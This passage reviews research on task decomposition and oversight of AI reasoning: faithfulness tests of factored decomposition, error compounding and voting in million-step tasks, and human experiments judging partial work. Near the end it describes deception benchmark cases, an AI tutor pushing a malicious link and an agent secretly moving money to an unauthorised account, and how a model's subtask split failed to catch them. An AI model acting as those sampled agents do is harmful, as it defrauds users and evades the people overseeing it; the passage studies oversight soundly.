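Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect of isolating subquestions, using a more capable model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They compared four ways of answering: directly, with a chain of thought, with subquestions answered in one context, and with subquestions answered in separate contexts (factored decomposition). The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four tests. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions need several facts, OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. Every prompt contained worked examples based on the same 14 questions. The figures in the table are percentages, except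 in the last row, which gives percentage points.

| | Direct | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average accuracy | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an added mistake | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
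| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions barely lowered accuracy, but answering each subquestion in isolation lowered it by nearly four points. On the science questions, the isolated method did worse than direct answering. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them unchanged instead of rewording them.

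Nobody can directly compare a model's written reasoning with its true reasoning, so the researchers measured faithfulness by changing what the model read. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. With a chain of thought, it often gave the same answer after reading only a small part of the reasoning, whereas with factored decomposition it needed to read much more.

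In another test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a mistake to one step, had the model rewrite the steps after it, and asked for the answer again. The answer changed for 9.6% of questions with a chain of thought and for 33.6% with factored decomposition. They count a change as a sign of faithfulness, since it means the written steps affect the answer. One could also read the figures as a measure of how easily a mistake carries through to the answer. The answer stays the same whether the model ignored the mistake or noticed it and recovered, so the test can't distinguish the two. Still, an overseer's correction to a wrong step should affect the answer more often in the factored system.

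The last test added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. All the methods lost accuracy, and the written reasoning did not mention the suggestion. Factored decomposition lost the least, since most of its calls did not include that sentence. Subtracting the losses from the averages gives about 73% accuracy for factored decomposition and 65% for a chain of thought. Factored decomposition would therefore be more accurate overall than a chain of thought if more than about a third of questions came with a misleading suggestion. It had no clear advantage when the bias was instead that the correct choice in every example was "A", which barely affected any of the methods that used written reasoning.

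These results come from one model and four tests, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that further training could change the trade-off. More faithful steps should help an overseer find wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much they help, because it didn't have people check the reasoning.

### Which tasks gain from written reasoning

The ten-point gain from a chain of thought on HotpotQA is unusually large for questions about facts. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering. In these papers, a chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, it raised the average score only from 56.1 to 56.8.

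The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. A chain of thought raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but gave little or no gain on common sense, reading or general language questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. There was also no overall improvement on MuSiQue, even though its questions have an obvious multi-step structure and, much like HotpotQA's, require a model to link several facts.

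Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why chain of thought helps so much in mathematics and logic. A model turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a set of equations, then solved the plan directly, solved it with a chain of thought, or passed it to a conventional solver. Writing out the steps improved execution, but the solver did better. Developers may therefore be able to give the steps to ordinary software, which is also easier to trust, for the tasks that gain most from writing them out. Sprague and colleagues add that even the small gains on other tasks may overstate the benefit of chain of thought, since it uses more computation than a direct answer.

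Written reasoning can also lower accuracy. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on tasks that psychologists had found people do worse when they deliberate. Accuracy dropped sharply on three kinds of task: picking up statistical patterns that are hard to put into words, recognising things by sight, and learning categories that have exceptions. In the worst case, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o, which answered directly. On three other tasks where deliberation hurts people, written reasoning left accuracy unchanged or improved it, so findings about people can suggest where it might hurt models, but each task still needs testing.

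Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 show much the same division. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, that includes 72 domains where reasoning gives little or no benefit, many of them involving simple recall. Several newer studies compare versions of a model that do and don't reason before answering:

- In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a test on educational data, reasoning added 3.4 points on judging how well questions separate strong students from weak ones. It cost 7.7 points on predicting which wrong answer students choose most often.
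- *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with reasoning switched on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on simple tasks with characters.
- In *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant. It hurt on some trick questions where the first answer was right and the model talked itself out of it.
- *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports gains on four of six benchmarks and a loss on LogiQA2, where the task is to recognise the structure of an argument.

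Studies agree less about how reasoning produces its gains. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* attributes some gains to fewer logical failures and others to better recovery after a failure. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates, after each step, how likely the model is to finish with the right answer. With reasoning, 61% of responses were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, up from 24% without it, while recoveries midway showed almost no increase. The two studies used different tasks and defined failure differently, so both could be right about their own cases.

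If success is nearly certain from the first step, an overseer who reads the later steps learns little about what decided the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found a clear case of this with a small Qwen3 model. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, the model mostly wrote reasoning in which no single step noticeably affected the outcome.

Accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls, according to a 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews one explanation, that smaller steps are easier but each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. The best length would then depend on how hard the subtasks are, and would shrink as models become more capable. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on questions about other people's beliefs,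 long deliberation was associated with wrong answers, and limiting its length helped.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

A mistake is more likely to matter when hundreds of steps follow it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with the multiplication model and turned it around to ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p and there is no correction, the length at which the success rate falls to s is

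H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy, which would look trivial on most benchmarks, lets the model finish a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

To test real models, the researchers designed a task that required no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of many five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Except for the smallest models, nearly every model got the first turn right. But even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

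Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, although the formula assumes that p is constant. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model had updated the total correctly, even if the total was already wrong, so the fall came from new mistakes rather than inherited ones.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial conversation histories with a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows that length has an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after a text full of mistakes, another mistake is likely. Very large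 models handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but past mistakes still made them less accurate.

Self-conditioning cannot lower the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters for work that can tolerate a few mistakes, where one mistake would otherwise stay isolated. It also gives an overseer a reason to act early, because correcting a wrong total in the text removes both the inherited mistake and the bad example. Deleting the earlier turns also helped, but instructing a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

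Qwen3's reasoning models showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The system also removes the model's earlier reasoning between turns, so it handles each turn afresh.

Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, while no model could reliably add more than six without reasoning. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. These figures date from September 2025 and describe an artificial task, although the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents.

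### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can help much more if it happens at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, the best models could write out a full solution for five or six disks, but with more disks they soon failed every time.

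Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, made a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt gave the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the position after it. A program rejected any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again. It collected valid replies until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call.

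Suppose a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, then

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The chance of getting s moves right is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power s. If one reply in a thousand is wrong and there is no voting, a million flawless moves are practically impossible. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks remain feasible.

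The calculation also shows why each call handles only one move. Copies can vote on a longer stretch only if their answers match on every move in it. At 99% accuracy per move, a stretch of 100 moves is entirely right 37% of the time, but a stretch of 1,000 is entirely right only about once in 23,000 attempts. The number of attempts needed for a vote therefore grows exponentially with the length of the stretch. In Meyerson and colleagues' design, small steps are useful mainly because correct answers can outvote errors after few attempts.

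GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, completed the whole puzzle without a mistake. However, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies. Rejecting long or badly formatted replies, instead of trying to repair them, reduced the number of moves on which both votes were wrong.

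The researchers suggest that such narrow steps would be easier to audit and contain, though they did not test this. A person overseeing the system could at least start by checking the moves that needed the most votes.

### Steps that are too small for recovery

That person would miss any move on which every copy makes the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports many such moves in a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with n red pieces and n blue pieces in a line, separated by one empty cell, and the player has to swap the two colors by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even large versions need far fewer moves than the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi.

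Making one call per move usually worked better than having the model write the whole solution in one response. Most moves were almost always right, but the model o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Its typical mistake was to leave one piece out of a long row of red pieces, so the board it passed on was too short. The next call received only that board, so the missing piece could not be detected.

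Voting makes errors more likely on a move that the model usually gets wrong. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the formula above gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning if it needs a three-vote lead and a 2% chance if it needs a ten-vote lead. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time at n = 14 and never at n = 15, where it met such a move.

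Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, also called LEAD, lets the model look slightly further than one move when there is a sign of trouble. At each position, it works as follows:

1. The model makes several separate predictions of the next move. If they all agree, the system accepts the move.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves in a single response. It does this from the current position and again from the position one move earlier.
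3. The system discards any prediction that contradicts the moves it has already accepted, and asks for another.
4. Each remaining prediction casts a vote for the current move. The process continues until one candidate leads by three votes.

A model can get a hard move right more often if it starts predicting one or two moves earlier. On GPT-5.2's hardest move at n = 15, predictions that began at that move were right 50% of the time, compared with 74% for those that began one move earlier and 100% for those that began two moves earlier. The table gives o4-mini's success rates over 50 attempts.

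| n | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most of the improvement came from combining predictions with different starting points. Without that, success at n = 13 fell back to zero, even with an eight-move lookahead. At n = 13, the method used about seven million tokens per solution, nearly five times as many as ordinary voting.

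LEAD also relies on disagreement between predictions to identify the hard moves. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, all 17 predictions for a move were often the same and wrong, so the system accepted the mistake without further checks. Pushkin and Abbé had to collect 70 predictions for each move to make disagreement likely enough. An overseer who inspects only the steps on which copies of a model disagree would also miss mistakes that all the copies make. Using different models might help, because the hard moves differed considerably between models.

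The best step size may also depend on how the system writes down its intermediate results. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi have numbers, while the checkers are long rows of identical letters, which are hard for language models to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the mistakes, but they leave this for future work. GPT-5.2 was an exception to the general rule, because in larger puzzles it did better without voting when it could complete any number of moves in each call.

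### Several tasks in one prompt

In these puzzles, each move depends on the one before, so it is hard to separate the effect of combining steps from the effect of mistakes carried over from earlier moves. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, avoided this problem by combining unrelated tasks. For each model, they selected questions that it had answered correctly in all three attempts. They then put up to 20 of these questions in one prompt and asked for all the answers in order. If a model's errors depended only on the individual question, its accuracy on each question would stay the same in a shared prompt.

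Accuracy fell for every model on a set of difficult science questions, and on most of the other datasets. Claude Opus 5's per-question accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when ten science questions shared a prompt, and several smaller models lost much more. The researchers measured the original accuracy in fresh runs, so lucky guesses during the selection don't explain the fall. A lack of space doesn't explain it either, since most responses used less than a quarter of the text the model could handle.

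The models were reasoning less about each question. In the open models, where the researchers could measure it, the reasoning per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions k:

reasoning with k questions / reasoning alone ≈ k^m, with a median m of −0.54.

When a prompt contained ten questions, each got about 29% of the reasoning it would have had alone. That was still enough for easy questions, and accuracy on two datasets of simple questions did not fall. But models failed much more often on questions that needed long reasoning, and a given model failed on largely the same ones whatever else was in the prompt.

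This gives factored decomposition an advantage unrelated to faithfulness, since a hard subtask in its own context would not have to share the model's effort with other subtasks. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that AI agents hand difficult steps to a helper with a fresh context. Their experiments covered only independent questions of the same type, so they don't show how large the effect is when one step feeds the next.

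### Who divides the task

The main limit of all this evidence is that most of the tasks came with a known, correct decomposition. Brackets determine the order of a calculation, Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan, and both puzzle studies supplied the strategy and a format for the position. A program could also work out the right answer to each step. These experiments therefore show how reliably models carry out a plan, but provide much less evidence about whether they can divide an unfamiliar problem or notice that someone has divided it badly. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study, the model had to write its own subquestions, and it had difficulties partly because some of them left out necessary context.

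Meyerson and colleagues have begun to work on this problem. In a preliminary version of their system, some calls propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The system gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, another task with a well-known correct method.

A person can divide the task instead. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested models on turning written requests into changes to a three-dimensional scene. Where a request was clear, Gowda used ordinary code instead of the model to find the right objects and choose the operation. A model with only half a billion parameters identified the right objects in 5% of test cases without the code and 91% with it. Eight of the nine models reached exactly the same score because the code was now doing that part for all of them.

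The same change lowered the best models' scores on choosing the operation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had got all 22 test cases right on their own, but the fixed code limited every model to 86%. The method also required someone to name the objects in the scene beforehand. The model still had to name any unlabelled object, and larger models generally did this better than small ones.

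## Experiments with people who see only part of a problem

A person who supervises an AI system step by step has to judge one piece of work without doing the rest of it. Researchers have put people in roughly this position since the 1970s. In the early studies, people guessed unknown quantities. Later studies used programming problems, arguments about film reviews, and questions that were difficult for a language model.

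### Splitting an estimate into parts

Most people don't know how many pairs of men's trousers the United States produces in a year, but they may have a fair idea of how many men live there and how many pairs each one buys. They can estimate the total by multiplying the two guesses. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested whether splitting an estimate this way makes it more accurate. They randomly assigned 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, to estimate quantities either directly or in parts.

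The table shows the typical error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the correct answer, or the reverse, whichever is larger. A ratio of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the correct answer.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.8 |
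| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.92 |

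Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. The typical error fell from a factor of 93 to less than a factor of two for car accidents, but rose from a factor of five to a factor of 47 for Argentine immigrants. The gains on shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong put the median gain on the large quantities at about 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median gain of about fourfold.

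MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier experiments and found a similar pattern. Splitting helped with all nine quantities that were both very large and unfamiliar. For six of the nine, all from one study, it cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller quantities on which people roughly agreed, it raised the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

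The results depend on how errors in the parts combine. If two guesses are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. More generally, suppose an estimate has k parts with independent errors of equal size, measured on a logarithmic scale. Then

typical error of the product = √k × typical error of one part.

With three parts, splitting helps only if the error in each part is less than 58% of the error in a direct estimate. If the errors always go in the same direction, the factor is k instead of √k, and the error in each part has to be less than a third of the direct error. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people's guesses about the parts varied as much as direct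 guesses about the total, and the errors in the parts were not independent. One part was the population of the United States, and the median guess was wrong by a factor of almost two, though in practical work someone could look that number up.

Splitting the problem mainly helped by preventing some enormous errors. It did not produce more nearly correct answers. Across all ten quantities, 9.0% of the estimates made in parts were within 10% of the correct answer, compared with 10.9% of the direct ones. People who worked in parts were slightly less overconfident, though they still expected 32.6% of their answers to be within 10%.

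Agreement between people was a poor guide to accuracy, and an overseer who relied on it would have chosen the worse estimates. About three quarters of the people who estimated the number of car accidents directly guessed below 1.5 million, when the correct answer was 24.1 million. Their guesses were closer together than those of the people who estimated it in parts, whose typical error was 50 times smaller.

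A misprint in one of the earlier studies shows how easily people overlook a mistake in a very large number. The paper said that a Philadelphia radio station had received 66.5 billion cards in a contest, when the true figure was 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the error. Dividing the number by the world's population would have given more than ten cards for every person on Earth.

Splitting can also help people estimate probabilities. To judge how likely a statement is to be true, a person can estimate its probability if some condition holds, its probability if the condition does not, and the probability of the condition itself. A formula then combines the three estimates. In two experiments with 32 general knowledge questions, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* found this method more accurate than direct judgement, and more consistent when people took the same test again.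 This is probably because combining several judgements reduces random errors and makes extreme answers less common.

In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum applied a related method to 12 yearly series of data, such as airline accidents and computer sales. They split each series by the causes that drove it up or down and forecast the parts separately. This cut the error by more than half on the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for using the method, but made little difference on the other three.

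*Judgmental forecasting*, a 2006 review by Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, repeats Goodwin and Wright's 1993 warning that splitting a judgement can also make it less accurate. This can happen if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgements tire people out. For example, an experienced doctor may be good at recognising a seriously ill patient but have no practice at estimating how often healthy people have a particular rash. The review found surprisingly few studies comparing split forecasts with whole ones. Many researchers had recommended splitting on faith, or because it leaves an audit trail that makes a forecast easier to defend.

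### Ten minutes on someone else's program

The people in these studies worked on every part of an estimate themselves. In a relay experiment in late 2018, each programmer instead worked on a problem for ten minutes and then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Goldhaber led the project with input from the non-profit Ought, and describes it with Evans in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that offers mathematical puzzles and automatically checks the final answers. Solving them usually requires a program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

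The 103 volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players, working alone, would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, the player could have solved at least 32 problems in 48 hours. Problems in the relay received an average of 72 minutes of work, but the work was unevenly spread, and only 25 problems had more than five turns.

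This comparison is rough because the experiment had no group of people working alone. The players were also new to the format and might have improved with practice. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems like these. Goldhaber later added that the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software, so the experiment provides little evidence about factored cognition in general.

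It does show clearly how people lose track of a problem. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. Sometimes reading it took the whole ten-minute turn. If each player adds notes that take half a minute to read, the twenty-first player needs ten minutes to read them and has no time left to work on the problem. Some players noticed this and spent their turns tidying the document, while others labelled their entries so that later players could skip some of them.

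The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. In a problem about prime numbers, one such task was to write a fast program that tests whether a number is prime. A programmer could do that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

Finding a mistake was much harder to turn into a separate task, since it often required understanding both the problem and the code. The longest relay had 41 players and almost seven hours of total working time. An error in a single line of code remained at the end and probably explains why they failed. Players could go back to the original problem, but each player's ten minutes was too short to work out again what they needed from it.

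### Judging an argument one step at a time

An overseer may only have to judge work, which could be easier than continuing it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes reading comprehension experiments on this. A judge who could see only a little of a text had to choose an honest expert's answer over a malicious expert's. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Its researchers had set up the task as a game, expecting participants to develop good strategies given rules and feedback, but that did not happen.

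In January 2020, Ought published a more structured experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues. An expert, in this case an Ought employee, read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false. The argument was a tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

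Each judge saw only one step of a tree, without the review or the other steps. For a lower step, the judge read the quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. For the top step, the judge assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their estimates. They accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

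This rule makes it easier to reject false claims, because the judges need to find only one bad step, but it also makes it easier to reject true ones. If judges reject a good step 10% of the time, they will reject a true claim with four steps 34% of the time.

The main dataset had 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. The depth-2 version added subclaims and had 4.2 steps on average.

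| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The published counts for depths 0 and 1 include two extra trees.)

At depth 2, ten of the eleven accepted claims were true. That would be valuable to an overseer who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims, even though the method rejected more than half of the true ones. However, the researchers chose the settings for combining the judgements after seeing the data, separately for each depth. They looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. They therefore used the same 49 trees to choose the settings and to test them.

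The settings chosen for depth 2 were also extreme. In effect, a single judge could cause a whole claim to fail by giving one step less than about a 23% chance of being true. With a more ordinary rule, requiring about three quarters of the judges to rate each step above 50%, accuracy fell to 0.59, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. The average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false.

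The experiment does not show that dividing an argument into more steps helps. The gap between depths 1 and 2 is only a few claims, and some depth-2 judges could read more text than those at depth 1. The people who built the trees also knew the purpose of the experiment and were instructed to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

The baseline judges, at depth 0, saw no evidence, and when they had to guess true or false, they were right for 20 of 51 claims. Comparing other judges with them shows that people who see evidence in pieces can do better than people who see none, but not how much accuracy people lose by not reading the whole review. A group of judges who read the whole review would have been a much more useful comparison. It would also have been easy to add, since a review might run to 5,000 characters, which takes a few minutes to read.

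### What the quotations left out

One of the false claims was that a film featured high-school activists. Its supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". Someone who read only those words could reasonably conclude that the activists were teenagers. The critic meant that they were immature adults in their twenties, and the review contained several hints about their age, including that one had finished college. But the hints were scattered, the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character rebuttal, and the judges accepted the claim.

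Ought describes the general problem with two probabilities. If S is the claim, q a quotation and t the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who thinks the claim is likely given q has made no mistake. Adding more judges would not help, because they would all read the same quotation and lack the same context. To reject the claim, someone who knows the whole text has to notice what is missing and find a way to include it in the step.

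The researchers examined nine false claims that passed under the more ordinary rule. In eight of them, judges had missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the critic was pleased it was spreading, but not that the critic was pleased because of its politics. The critic in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history.

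Unlike the ages of the activists, this gap was visible within a single step, but judges still missed it. The second expert could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations, and no quotation from the review could show that the argument lacked something. In some arguments, nobody can identify a faulty step even when they know the conclusion is wrong.

The same rule rejected 12 true claims. In half of these cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, one review had a long paragraph about the small humiliations suffered by a character called Ruth. The paragraph made clear that the critic liked the film, but no single sentence in it did. Slow-building themes disappeared from the book summaries in Wu and colleagues' study in much the same way. Mistakes by the people who built the trees also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

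Ought proposed to let rebuttals make claims of their own, simplify the individual steps and build larger trees. It hoped that trees of depth five could be used to judge a wider range of claims reliably than trees of depth two, and that the method would eventually work for claims about whole collections of books. But according to *automating reasoning about the future at ought*, the organisation ended these experiments in late 2019 and moved on to Elicit, a tool for forecasters. It did so without testing whether deeper trees would do better or worse. Evans (2020) announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-up, but nobody replied.

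### Giving people the subtasks a model is unsure of

A newer experiment asked people for help only with the parts of a question that a language model was unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* calls this subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask where its confidence was below 80%. GPT-5-mini then combined the subtask answers into a final one. Each question had about nine subtasks on average, and people had to answer one in five.

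Participants could see the original question and the model's proposed answers, so they had more context than Ought's judges, but they could affect the final answer only through the subtasks. The researchers recruited 62 participants online for this condition and kept the 59 who passed attention checks. They tested the method on 122 questions for which GPT-5-mini had low confidence in its overall answer. The table compares the method with people answering unaided and with the model alone. The percentages for people use the majority answer to each question.

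| Dataset | Questions | People unaided | With subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench (mostly reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
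| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 57.1% | 0% | 85.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

On three datasets, subtasks raised accuracy 10 to 25 points above that of unaided people. The paper's main text lists a gain of zero on the three deception datasets, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero. Overall, the method did worse than either people or the model alone.

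The three gains are less impressive than they look. People contributed almost nothing to the largest gain, on QuALITY. They had to answer only 0.5% of the subtasks, and the final answers were only as accurate as the model's alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain came from two questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles. The researchers think that splitting these questions gave people something specific to look up.

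FACTS Search provides the best evidence that people's answers to subtasks can help. People had to answer nearly half of its subtasks, and accuracy was higher than for unaided people or the model alone. Many of the questions required several separate facts, such as the year of one event and the name of someone who took office that year. A person can find each fact with an ordinary web search, without knowing how it fits into the question. But there were only 20 questions, so the gain over unaided people was two more correct answers.

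The science questions in GPQA Diamond often required people to consider several technical constraints at once. The number of correct answers fell from six out of 12 to one. For some questions, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask answer, so it asked for no help, and the final answer was still wrong. The unaided score may be slightly too high, because the correct option always came first and people chose the first option unusually often.

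When dividing BIG-Bench tasks into subtasks, the model sometimes left out the hard part. In some logic puzzles, it turned each speaker's statement into formal logic but created no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. That was left to the final step, in which no human took part.

In the deception datasets, participants read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions, and the question was whether the AI had behaved suspiciously. In one example from Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None covered the link or the tutor's behaviour. In an example from SHADE-Arena, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model created 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns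 and payment checks and answered them all with high confidence, leaving none for people.

The researchers conclude that the model had divided the subject of the conversation instead of the question about it. Every subtask answer could then be correct without helping anyone detect the deception. All 17 final answers were wrong, although guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right. The final step may therefore often have produced something that did not answer the question.

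Having the model ask for help when its confidence is low could not solve this problem. On the full deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence in its overall answers was almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The model was often confident and wrong, particularly on SHADE-Arena. A person who sees only the steps a model is unsure of may never see the most important ones.

Without the 17 deception questions, the three methods had similar scores. The subtask method got 36 of the remaining 105 questions right, unaided people got 34, and the model got 32. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions.

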